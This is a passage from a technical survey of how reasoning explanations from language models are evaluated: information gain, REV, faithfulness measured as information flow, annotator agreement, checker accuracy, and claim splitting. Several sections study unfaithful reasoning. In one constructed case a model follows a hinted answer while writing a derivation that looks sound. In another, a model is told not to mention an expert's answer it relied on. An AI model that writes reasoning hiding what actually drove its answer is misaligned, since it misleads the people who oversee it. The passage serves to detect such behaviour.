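| (nothing yet) | 1/16 | |
| Lind joined the clinic in 2015 | 1/8 | 1 |
| The clinic closed its night ward in 2021 | 1/2 | 2 |
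| The night ward shut in 2021 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2021 minus 2015 is 6 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The third step is as well grounded as the second but repeats it, so it adds no information. ReCEval again scores the whole explanation by its worst step, which gives zero.

Requiring a positive gain at every step is harsh, because a writer often has to state a fact whose use becomes clear only later. Prasad and colleagues found that only 73 percent of good human-written explanations met this requirement, compared with 35 to 39 percent of those with an inserted repetition, paraphrase or irrelevant sentence. When they measured the gain over runs of three steps, 92 percent of the human-written explanations had positive gains throughout. The gain was better than ROSCOE's scores at detecting irrelevant sentences (a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.54), slightly better at detecting paraphrases, and worse at detecting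 word-for-word repetition, where comparing the sentences directly is enough.

The predictor reads the steps but not the context, so copying a useful sentence from the context counts as progress. This seems right, because an explanation is partly meant to pick out the sentences that matter. The target is the answer the model gave, whether or not it is correct, so a step that leads firmly to a wrong answer has a high gain.

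### Subtracting an empty restatement

The simplest way to make an answer predictable is to state it. "She had worked there for six years because she had been there for six years" would help any predictor, though it explains nothing. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with this by comparing each explanation with an empty one. They turn the question and the answer into a single sentence, b, which restates both and gives no reason. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score of an explanation r for an answer y is then

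REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

where g′ reads only the restatement and g reads the explanation as well. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 1/4 and g gives it 1/2, the explanation is worth 1 bit. One that merely repeats b leaves the probability at 1/4 and scores zero. One that argues for the kitchen counter might lower it to 1/8 and score −1.

Two older measures, which count how often an explanation helps a model pick the right answer, gave the empty restatements high scores, while REV gave them low scores. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters on 230 commonsense questions. On a well-known collection of logic examples, REV was close to zero even for explanations written by people, because most followed a template of the form "A implies B".

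Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the score can never be higher than −log g′[b](y), the surprisal of the answer y given b. Since b contains the answer, an evaluator that copied it from b would give y a probability of 1, and every explanation would score zero or less. Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on one set of commonsense questions, which was possible only because the evaluator given b often assigned that answer a probability well below 1. The score thus reflects the evaluator's limitations as well as the explanation's merits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the evaluator can change the results.

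REV also conflicts with groundedness. It measures information beyond the question, and commonsense questions come with no document, so an explanation has to bring in outside facts to score well. If there were a document, a claim-by-claim check would mark many of those facts as unsupported. REV also doesn't test whether the facts are true. When Chen and colleagues scored reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA, both models had written reasoning that supported whatever answer they gave. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59 percent.

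### Faithfulness as a flow of information

ROSCOE, ReCEval and REV score explanations using text alone, so two models that wrote the same words for different reasons would get the same score. Prasad and colleagues accept this limit and leave open whether an explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning. A measure of faithfulness needs to include information about how the model behaves.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a response by three variables: the prompt P, the reasoning trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the trace, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, some influence goes directly from P to A, and a reader of the trace cannot see it. If no influence takes the direct path, then someone who knows the trace should learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt.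 Conditional mutual information expresses this:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the trace C, and H(A | P, C) is the uncertainty given both the trace and the prompt P. A trace is *complete* if these two uncertainties are nearly equal.

Suppose half of a set of prompts about Mara Lind include a note suggesting "six years" and the other half a note suggesting "nine years". The model always follows the note, but always writes the same vague trace about her career. Given only the trace, the two answers are equally likely, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. Given the prompt as well, the answer is certain. The conditional mutual information is therefore 1 bit, which is exactly the influence of the note. If the model had written in each trace which note it was following, the conditional mutual information would be zero.

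The calculation needs many prompts, because a single response has no variation to measure. If the model gives the same answer to every prompt, H(A | C) is zero and so is the conditional mutual information, whatever the trace contains. For example, if a model answered "oranges and lemons" from memory even when the context reported a different outcome, its trace would still count as complete.

Jia and colleagues therefore set two further conditions. A trace is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning that H(A | C) is low. It is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the trace changes the answer. When the answer is memorized, the trace is not necessary, because editing it would not change the answer. Nobody can establish necessity by reading transcripts, since it concerns what would have happened with a different trace.

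Jia and colleagues call these three conditions logically independent, which is not quite right. Uncertainty cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ I(P; A | C) ≤ H(A | C)

and a trace that settles the answer entirely must also be complete, as long as both quantities come from the same probability distribution. Necessity is separate from the other two. A model could choose its answer first and then write a trace that argues for it. The trace would be sufficient and complete without having caused anything.

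*What the estimators assume.* Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so Jia and colleagues use approximations. For sufficiency, they measure how uncertain a separate reference model is about the answer after reading the trace. For completeness, they compare two distributions:

D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Its average over prompts and traces equals the conditional mutual information, provided that p(A | C) is the true distribution of answers given the trace. p(A | C) is approximated by running the model again with the answer blocked from attending to the prompt, that is, from drawing on it directly. This assumes that the model still behaves normally under a restriction it did not have when it wrote the answer. It also assumes that the block removes all information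 from the prompt that the written trace leaves out. That is doubtful, because the model built its internal representations of the trace while attending to the prompt, and they may carry more information than the words do.

A version for models whose inner workings are not public uses a reference model for both distributions. It measures whether the *reference* model needs the prompt, which may differ from what the original model did. This can be badly misleading for necessity, because if the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, removing the trace changes little, even if the original model relied on the trace.

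The third approach uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each word's representation would alter the model's support for its answer. The prompt's share of this sensitivity indicates a direct path from prompt to answer, and the trace's share indicates reliance on the reasoning. This approach assumes that the effects of very small changes are a guide to the effects of large ones, such as deleting a hint or rewriting a step.

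Jia and colleagues compared these estimates for two models that received hints. One acknowledged the hint's influence in 89 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and the other in 54 percent. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the first model as more faithful, as expected, but the divergence-based measure of necessity ranked the second higher. The divergence for completeness also became erratic when the model was nearly certain of its answers, as trained models often are. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for any of the measures, and Jia and colleagues describe them as diagnostics, not definitive tests.

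### Dependence between the steps

A trace can also be unfaithful in its interior, if the model relies on different earlier steps from the ones that the text presents as its reasons. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this. A capable language model reads the trace and draws a graph of which earlier steps each step needs. Let q be the question, Aᵢ the i-th step and σᵢ the steps that support it. The total dependence of Aᵢ on what came before has two parts:

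- I(Aᵢ; σᵢ | q), the dependence on the steps that support it,
- I(Aᵢ; all other earlier steps | q, σᵢ), the dependence on anything else.

They add these up over all the steps and the final answer. Unfaithfulness is the share of the total that falls under "anything else". A second score, inefficiency, is the share that belongs to steps that do not support the answer, either directly or through other steps. A model that includes such steps is inefficient, but it can still be faithful if it really follows them. A model whose steps all support the answer is unfaithful if it draws on steps it does not present as reasons, even though it is efficient.

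Inefficiency resembles a lack of informativeness, but it concerns how the model uses its own steps, not how useful they are to a reader. For one 30-billion-parameter model, inefficiency was about 36 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 55 percent on questions that combine several facts. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answers were correct. Removing the steps that led nowhere and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

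Every term in these sums is conditioned on the question, so if the model answers straight from the question and ignores its steps, both parts of the answer's dependence are zero and its score is 0/0. In less extreme cases the score still changes. When Liu and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert agreed with it and told the model not to mention this, the unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent on the mathematics problems. The conditional mutual information between prompt and answer is better suited to detecting direct shortcuts, while the graph adds detail about what happens inside the trace.

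### Why none of the three criteria implies another

A few constructed cases show that groundedness, informativeness and faithfulness do not always occur together. All the cases use the context and the question about Mara Lind. The verification rate allows inferences and excludes arithmetic.

In an example of a sound derivation, the model writes "Lind joined in 2015. The ward closed in 2021. So she had worked there for six years", and this is how it reached the answer.

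An explanation can give background details but omit the facts used to reach the answer. For example, a model writes "The clinic is in Oslo. Lind became its head nurse. It had a night ward." It then answers "six years", which it worked out from dates it never mentions.

**Copied answer.** The prompt includes a note in which a colleague suggests "six years". The model adopts this answer and writes the sound derivation word for word. If the colleague had suggested "nine years", the model would have given that answer instead.

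**Outside assumption.** The model writes, "Nurses train at a clinic for a year before they join it. Lind therefore began in 2014. The ward closed in 2021. So she had worked there for seven years." The model did reason this way, and a different assumption about the training period would have changed its answer.

The model works out the answer from the dates but writes an explanation with invented ages: "Lind joined the clinic at 30. She was 36 when the ward closed."

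**Honest guess.** The model writes "I will guess", guesses, and happens to say "six years".

| Case | Grounded | Informative | Faithful | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| Scenery | yes | no | no | 3/3 |
| Copied answer | yes | yes | no | 3/3 |
| Outside assumption | no | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| Invented ages | no | yes | no | 0/2 |
| Honest guess | nothing to check | no | yes | 0/0 |

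None of the three properties, groundedness, informativeness and faithfulness, implies another. The scenery is grounded but uninformative, and the copied answer is grounded and informative but unfaithful. The invented ages are informative but ungrounded. The outside assumption is faithful but ungrounded, and the honest guess is faithful but uninformative.

The last of these depends on how one defines faithfulness. "I will guess" accurately describes what the model did, so it is faithful in the ordinary sense. But it does not meet Jia and colleagues' sufficiency condition, because nobody could predict "six years" from it. Under their definition, a fully faithful trace must also be informative in this sense.

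The verification rate detects the outside assumption and the invented ages, but it gives the scenery the same perfect score as the sound derivation. A measure such as ReCEval's information gain could distinguish those two, and training could use it to penalize uninformative steps.

A measure based only on the text cannot distinguish the copied answer from the sound derivation, because the words are identical. The copied answer also gets a far higher rate than the outside assumption, although only the outside assumption would let a reader find the mistake. A researcher has to intervene to expose the copied answer, for instance by changing the colleague's note and running the model again.

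## Human-labelled reasoning steps and the accuracy of automatic checkers

A verification rate reflects an invented age or an outside assumption only if the checker judges that claim correctly. Most checkers are language models, so researchers test them by comparing their verdicts with human labels. In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues published REVEAL, an early set of such labels for step-by-step reasoning about facts.

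### How people labelled the steps in REVEAL

The 704 questions in REVEAL come from four collections. Some are yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge or knowledge of sports, some require two facts from Wikipedia, and some ask for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three long-outdated models (GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2) wrote 1,002 chains of reasoning, with 3,360 steps in total.

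Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant to the answer, and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. For a fact, they read a passage and chose one of four labels: full support, partial support, contradiction or no support. For an inference, they judged whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps. Facts and inferences were labelled in separate tasks because checking a fact requires close reading of a passage, while checking an inference requires thinking about the whole argument. Five people labelled nearly every item, and each wrote a short justification.

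A search system supplied the passages, fetching three Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 words each for every factual step. Annotators read them in turn until one supported or contradicted the step. The models had answered from memory, without being shown these paragraphs or any other context. The share of supported steps in REVEAL therefore depends on what the models knew, what Wikipedia covers and what the search found. It does not measure how closely a model keeps to its input.

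REVEAL is still useful for testing checkers, because each label concerns one step and one passage. But it leaves out some mistakes that models can make only when they are given a document, such as attaching a detail from it to the wrong person or thing, or claiming that information is missing when it is there. Pham and colleagues labelled reasoning from ten newer models that did receive the context as input, and their error categories include both mistakes.

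### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

The retrieved paragraphs fully supported 43.8 percent of the factual steps in REVEAL. At least one step lacked full support in 77.3 percent of the chains, while only 18.5 percent contained a logical error. Of the 1,002 chains, 200 had neither problem.

Two annotation rules keep the number of logical errors down, and the search inflates the number of factual failures, so the results do not show that these models reasoned well but knew little. Annotators took the stated facts as given when they judged the logic, and they did not judge inferences that came after an illogical step. About a quarter of the questions asked for estimates, and Jacovi and colleagues chose these questions partly because Wikipedia rarely contains the figures needed to check them.

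To see what lay behind the missing support, they re-examined 40 unsupported steps, ten from each collection of questions. Nineteen were false and 21 were correct. The correct ones had failed for several reasons:

- In 13 cases the passage was relevant, but the annotator needed further knowledge or reasoning to confirm the step, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga or what the initials ACM stand for.
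- In six cases the search had returned irrelevant passages.
- One step made two claims, and the passage supported only one of them.
- One step referred to "Brown" without saying that this was the basketball player Jaylen Brown, so the search looked for the wrong thing.

Jacovi and colleagues estimate from this that imperfect retrieval caused roughly half of the unsupported cases. But they counted irrelevant passages in only seven of the 40 cases, which suggests a smaller share. The more common obstacle was the gap between what a passage states and what a well-informed reader can conclude from it. Better search would not close that gap, which also exists when the model's input is the source.

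In all, 38.6 percent of the factual steps were unsupported. If about half of those were true, roughly one factual step in five was correct but counted against the model. A sample of 40 steps is too small for a precise figure, and the share of false steps could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds.

### How far people agree

The labels are uncertain. Jacovi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic, which is modest for trained annotators who had been through three pilot rounds.

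If fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for a step, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole chain to a separate set of unresolved cases. They moved 18 percent of the chains they collected, which left the 1,002 chains. For factual steps, annotators disagreed most often about how much world knowledge to apply and where one label ended and the next began. For logical steps, they disagreed most often about calculations and units. Tests of checkers use only the resolved chains, so they leave out the cases that people found hardest.

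Pham and colleagues report much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two annotators) of 0.82 over 2,044 steps. Their task was easier to agree on in some ways, because annotators chose between two labels instead of four and could first reject a reasoning trace as unsuitable. But they labelled only traces on which automatic judges had disagreed. Clear instructions and a context that the model used probably help, but the two studies' designs are too different to show by how much.

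Experts can also disagree with each other. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, specialists compared facts in summaries of cancer research with the original abstracts, and agreement among them was between 0.36 and 0.43. A panel of five language models, which accepted a fact if four of the five did, agreed with the panel of experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.67. Panels have an advantage in such comparisons because individual errors tend to cancel out.

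People also make plain mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on whether passages supported the sentences that cited them. The two disagreed mostly about partial support. Another person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the first human judge. Some of the original judges had missed support because they had not read the passage carefully, and some had marked full support where there was none.

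### How the first checkers did on REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues tested several checkers on the resolved chains and scored them by macro-F1, which weights every label equally.

| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 model trained on entailment | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
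| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

The model that was best at checking support was by far the smallest in the table, with 11 billion parameters. Its training on entailment between short texts suited comparing one step with one paragraph, but was of little use for checking logic, where it had the lowest score. The larger models had the opposite weakness on logic. They accepted nearly everything, so they did well on correct inferences, but their F1 on incorrect ones was only about 33 to 47.

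All the checkers were less accurate at telling contradicted claims from unsupported ones than at judging only whether the source supports a claim. A study that reports contradicted and unsupported claims separately therefore relies on the less accurate verdicts.

Judging a chain step by step also worked better than judging it as a whole. PaLM-2-L scored 76.4 when Jacovi and colleagues combined its verdicts on individual steps, and 61.9 when it gave one verdict per chain.

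### How accurate checkers are now

The usual benchmark for checkers today is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven human-labelled datasets, including REVEAL. Its test set has 29,320 claims from summaries, answers to questions and other texts, each with a source document. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of *sensitivity* (the share of supported claims that the checker accepts) and *specificity* (the share of unsupported claims that it rejects). A checker that guesses at random scores 50 percent.

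*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5 percent for a system that combines three commercial models, level with the best entry on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they finalized it before running the test and released its verdict on every claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.6 for Qwen3-32B, an open model with no special training for the task. Progress has been slow, even though language models improved greatly at most other tasks over the same period.

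Scores vary widely between the datasets in the average. The six leading systems on the leaderboard scored between 88.6 and 91.6 on REVEAL, but only about 60 on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. Most checkers are also better at accepting supported claims than at rejecting unsupported ones. On average, two of the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but rejected only about 66 percent of unsupported ones. On a set of news summaries that were mostly right, one of the two rejected only 37 percent of the unsupported claims.

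Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make quite different mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with Bespoke-7B, a small specialized checker, and found that their average balanced accuracies were about a point apart. On five of 14 datasets, however, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's rates were nearly the reverse.

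Better instructions make automatic checkers somewhat more accurate. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told models to split each claim into parts, look for evidence for each part and then combine the verdicts. This raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 points across three datasets, although splitting claims introduces new errors. The best model, o4-mini, was between 80 and 87 percent accurate, depending on the dataset.

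### Errors in the benchmarks

Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are errors in the human labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four language models on the examples and kept the cases where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three further automatic judges then had to approve that model's reasoning. People inspected the remaining 344 cases and found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7 percent of all the examples) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1 percent). Of the 100 examples from REVEAL, ten were ambiguous.

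Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised the macro-F1 of the reasoning model o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a specialized checker with 7 billion parameters, fell from second to fifth place among nine models. With a few worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached 88.7 overall and 96.7 on the 90 remaining examples from REVEAL.

These scores probably overstate the checkers' accuracy. The audit looked only at cases where a model's verdict differed from the label, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. It left in errors that people and all four models shared. Seo and colleagues had also removed many unclear statements before the audit, and they warn against applying their figure of 16 percent faulty examples to the full benchmarks. A strong checker's accuracy on clear claims probably lies between the leaderboard's figures and theirs.

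In a sample of 100 claims from REVEAL, 94 were clear enough to check without more context, far more than in most of the other datasets. But Seo and colleagues considered 26 of the 94 trivial because they repeated the source so closely. This may be one reason checkers score so well on REVEAL.

### Matching words and following an argument

Benchmarks made up largely of near-quotations are a poor test of how a checker will handle reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact and sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. In most cases, GPT-4o-mini simply found a matching passage. It rarely checked a claim through several successive steps, doing so in at most about 0.9 percent of cases in any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch discarded the roughly one-fifth of examples where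 GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. Those were probably harder than average, so the benchmark may require a little more reasoning than their figures suggest.

One example pairs the claim that water boils at 100°C with a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are the same. A much smaller model that wrote out its reasoning accepted the claim, but its reasoning included the statement that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F, so the checker itself reached the right verdict through a faulty step.

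Godbole and Jia found that all five checkers they tested relied heavily on word overlap between a claim and its source. The checkers tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap.

This bias is a problem when checking reasoning traces. In the example about the nurse Mara Lind, "Lind had worked at the clinic for six years" is a sound conclusion, although the number six appears nowhere in the context. "Lind joined the clinic in 2019" is a misreading, although every word of it, including the year, comes from the context. A checker that relies on matching words could get both wrong. Seo and colleagues also found that MiniCheck, which did well on most datasets, trailed o1 by more than 15 points on CoverBench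 and more than 10 on Hover, two benchmarks that require more complex reasoning. A high score on LLM-AggreFact therefore does not guarantee that a checker can judge inferences.

### What checker errors do to the verification rate

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, close to the averages for the two commercial models above. It checks 1,000 claims, of which the context supports 900. It accepts 810 of the supported claims and wrongly accepts 30 of the 100 unsupported ones, so the reported verification rate is 84 percent, although the context supports 90 percent of the claims.

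In general, if θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the expected reported rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The table shows the results for this checker and for a better one, whose sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.85 are close to those of Hobbs and Hinson's system on REVEAL.

| True rate | Reported (0.9 and 0.7) | Reported (0.96 and 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 56% |
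| 75% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% |
| 95% | 87% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 96% |

The weaker checker overstates the share of supported claims when the true share is below 75 percent and understates it when the true share is above that, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows for the same two values. The checker also makes differences look smaller. A model that improves from 90 to 95 percent halves its unsupported claims, but its reported rate rises by only three points, from 84 to 87 percent.

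The checker's errors distort the list of rejected claims even more than the rate. Of the 160 claims that this checker rejects in the example, 90 are supported, so someone who used the list to find mistakes would waste more than half of their effort. If 95 percent of the claims were truly supported, nearly three-quarters of the rejections would be false alarms.

A checker's errors on individual claims compound when it judges a whole explanation. If an explanation has ten claims, all supported, and the checker accepts each supported claim with probability 0.9, the explanation passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, assuming the errors are independent. With a checker that accepts about 96 percent of supported claims, the figure is 66 percent. A lenient checker makes the opposite error, accepting claims that the source doesn't support. On one set of summaries, Godbole and Jia found that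 GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries containing at least one by up to 29.8 points.

### Correcting the rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a reported rate of 84 percent, this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 90 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

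The correction depends on three assumptions. The checker must do better than chance, meaning that q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1. The human labels used to measure its sensitivity and specificity must be right. Both rates must also be the same for the labelled claims as for the claims in the study, although Lee and colleagues point out that the proportion of supported claims may differ between the two sets.

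*The cost in precision.* Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies any uncertainty in the numerator. If a checker judges n claims, and people have labelled m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported claims to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 checked claims and labelled sets of 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95 percent interval around a corrected rate of 90 percent extends about ten points in each direction, too wide to distinguish 90 percent from 95. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the checker's sensitivity, because most claims are supported. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 150 of the 200 to supported claims and narrow the interval to about eight points in each direction.

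People could instead use the same 200 labels to check a random sample of the model's claims directly, which would give an interval of about four points in each direction without a checker. Lee and colleagues found that corrected automatic judging is more precise than this direct check only if the judge is accurate enough, and that its advantage is greatest when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judge models they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough. Verification rates are often far above one half, which further weakens the case for a mediocre checker. With the better checker from the table, the two methods are about equally precise.

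These intervals also treat claims as independent, although claims from the same explanation often fail together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews into similar and dissimilar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, while also varying the sensitivity and specificity. A study of reasoning could resample whole explanations in the same way.

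*Errors in the human labels.* The correction formula can remove the checker's errors, but it reproduces the annotators' errors. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 labelled claims, annotators recognize all 100 unsupported claims but also mark 27 of the 900 supported ones as unsupported. The checker accepts most of those 27, and each acceptance counts as an error, so its measured specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.57. The corrected rate of supported claims is then 87.3 percent, the same share that the annotators marked as supported, instead of the true 90 percent.

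When a researcher compares two models, the third assumption is the most likely to fail, since the checker may judge one model's claims more accurately than the other's. Suppose that 90 percent of each model's claims are supported, but model B paraphrases more than model A, so the checker accepts 85 percent of B's supported claims and 90 percent of A's. The reported rates are 84 percent for A and 79.5 percent for B. If the researcher corrects both with the values measured on A, the results are 90 and 82.5 percent, which widens a false gap of 4.5 points to 7.5.

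*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found differences of this kind in a related task, judging whether answers to exam questions were correct. For biology questions, one judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 when a judge is no better than chance, was 0.18 on answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from another. In one comparison, the shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

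A safer method is to label a random sample of each model's claims and use the checker only to refine the result. In its simplest form, the estimate is

human rate on the sample + (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on the sample)

If people find support for 90 percent of the claims in B's sample, and the checker accepts 80 percent of that sample and 79.5 percent of all B's claims, the method estimates that 89.5 percent of all B's claims are supported. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method remained reliable when the checker treated the two models differently. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the true rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the rest. The sample therefore has to be random, and each new model needs its own labelled sample.

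## Experiments on splitting explanations into claims

Annotators' labels on a random sample of claims correct for the checker's mistakes, but not for the effect of the splitting method, because the annotators and the checker judge the same list of claims. A different method would have produced a different list, and often a different share of supported claims. Several studies have measured this effect by splitting the same texts in different ways.

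### The same text, split differently

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) applied three published prompts for splitting text into claims to the same 396 long answers from Bing Chat, using the same language model each time. Two prompts produced about 18 and 23 claims per answer. The FActScore prompt, which is designed to extract the smallest possible facts, produced 58.

The score also depends on the splitting method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several methods on the same biographies and got different FActScores. With one method, only 86 percent of the claims followed from the sentence they came from, so the biographies' score partly reflected the splitter's errors. The study recommends discarding the claims that don't follow before checking the rest.

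Occasional errors by a decent splitter seem to matter much less than the choice of splitting method. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a way of checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen splits and found problems in 11, mostly small ones such as a slight change of meaning. Correcting those splits by hand changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. Human and automatic splits also differ. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same splitter throughout, and verification rates from studies with different splitters are hard to compare.

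### What a good split must satisfy

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three criteria. A sentence from the explanation about the nurse Mara Lind can illustrate them: "The clinic closed its night ward in 2021 because of budget cuts."

- *Entailment*: if the text is true, every claim must be true. "The clinic closed in 2021" fails, because only the ward closed.
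- *Coverage*: the claims must include everything in the text that someone could check, and leave out what nobody could. A split that omits the budget cuts fails.
- *Decontextualization*: each claim must make sense alone and keep its original meaning. "It closed in 2021" fails.

They deliberately leave out atomicity, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) does require claims to be indivisible. Its annotators wrote 4,956 claims for 500 Chinese answers, and the models tested reproduced few of them. The best model without training for the task scored about 21 out of 100 for exact matches, and 44 when close wording also counted. The models were small. The low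 scores also do not show that their splits were bad, because two sound splits can word the same claim differently.

To compare splitters, Metropolitansky and Larson used the same collection of 396 Bing Chat answers. Three annotators marked which of its 6,490 sentences contained a checkable fact. GPT-4o then split the answers using the researchers' own method, Claimify, and three earlier ones, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. GPT-4o also did most of the judging, and its verdicts on entailment matched the researchers' for 75 of 80 sampled claims.

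| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the text, but it drops over two-fifths of the checkable details, and an invented detail among those would never be checked. DnD keeps the most details but produces many claims that do not follow from the text. Claimify best balances keeping details with staying faithful to the text, though it discards sentences whose meaning it cannot determine (3.2 percent with GPT-4o). A verification rate would leave those sentences out of its denominator, so a study should report how many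 there were.

For the last column, Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether adding context to a claim would change its verdict, because people give inconsistent answers when asked whether a claim has "enough" context. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a search might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and lead the checker to reject the claim. In the test, GPT-4o wrote the fullest version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the results. The verdict differed for between 11.5 and 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of those differences arose because the searches can return different pages for the two versions, which would not happen with a checker that reads the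 whole of a short context.

### Small claims and claims that stand alone

Decontextualization counteracts splitting because it adds information back to each claim. For example, "She became head nurse in 2019" is a small claim. The decontextualized version, "Mara Lind, who joined the Oslo clinic in 2015, became its head nurse in 2019", can be understood on its own but contains several facts, and an error in any of them could make the whole claim fail.

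*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested claims from biographies of people with ambiguous names, and every way of adding context made checking more accurate than using the bare atomic claims. Longer claims generally did better, so the study looks for the least context that removes the ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the *Molecular Facts* method takes identifying details from the model's own knowledge, which can add errors to the claim. When the source is one patient's record, there is usually no one else to confuse with the patient, so filling in pronouns and dates may be enough.

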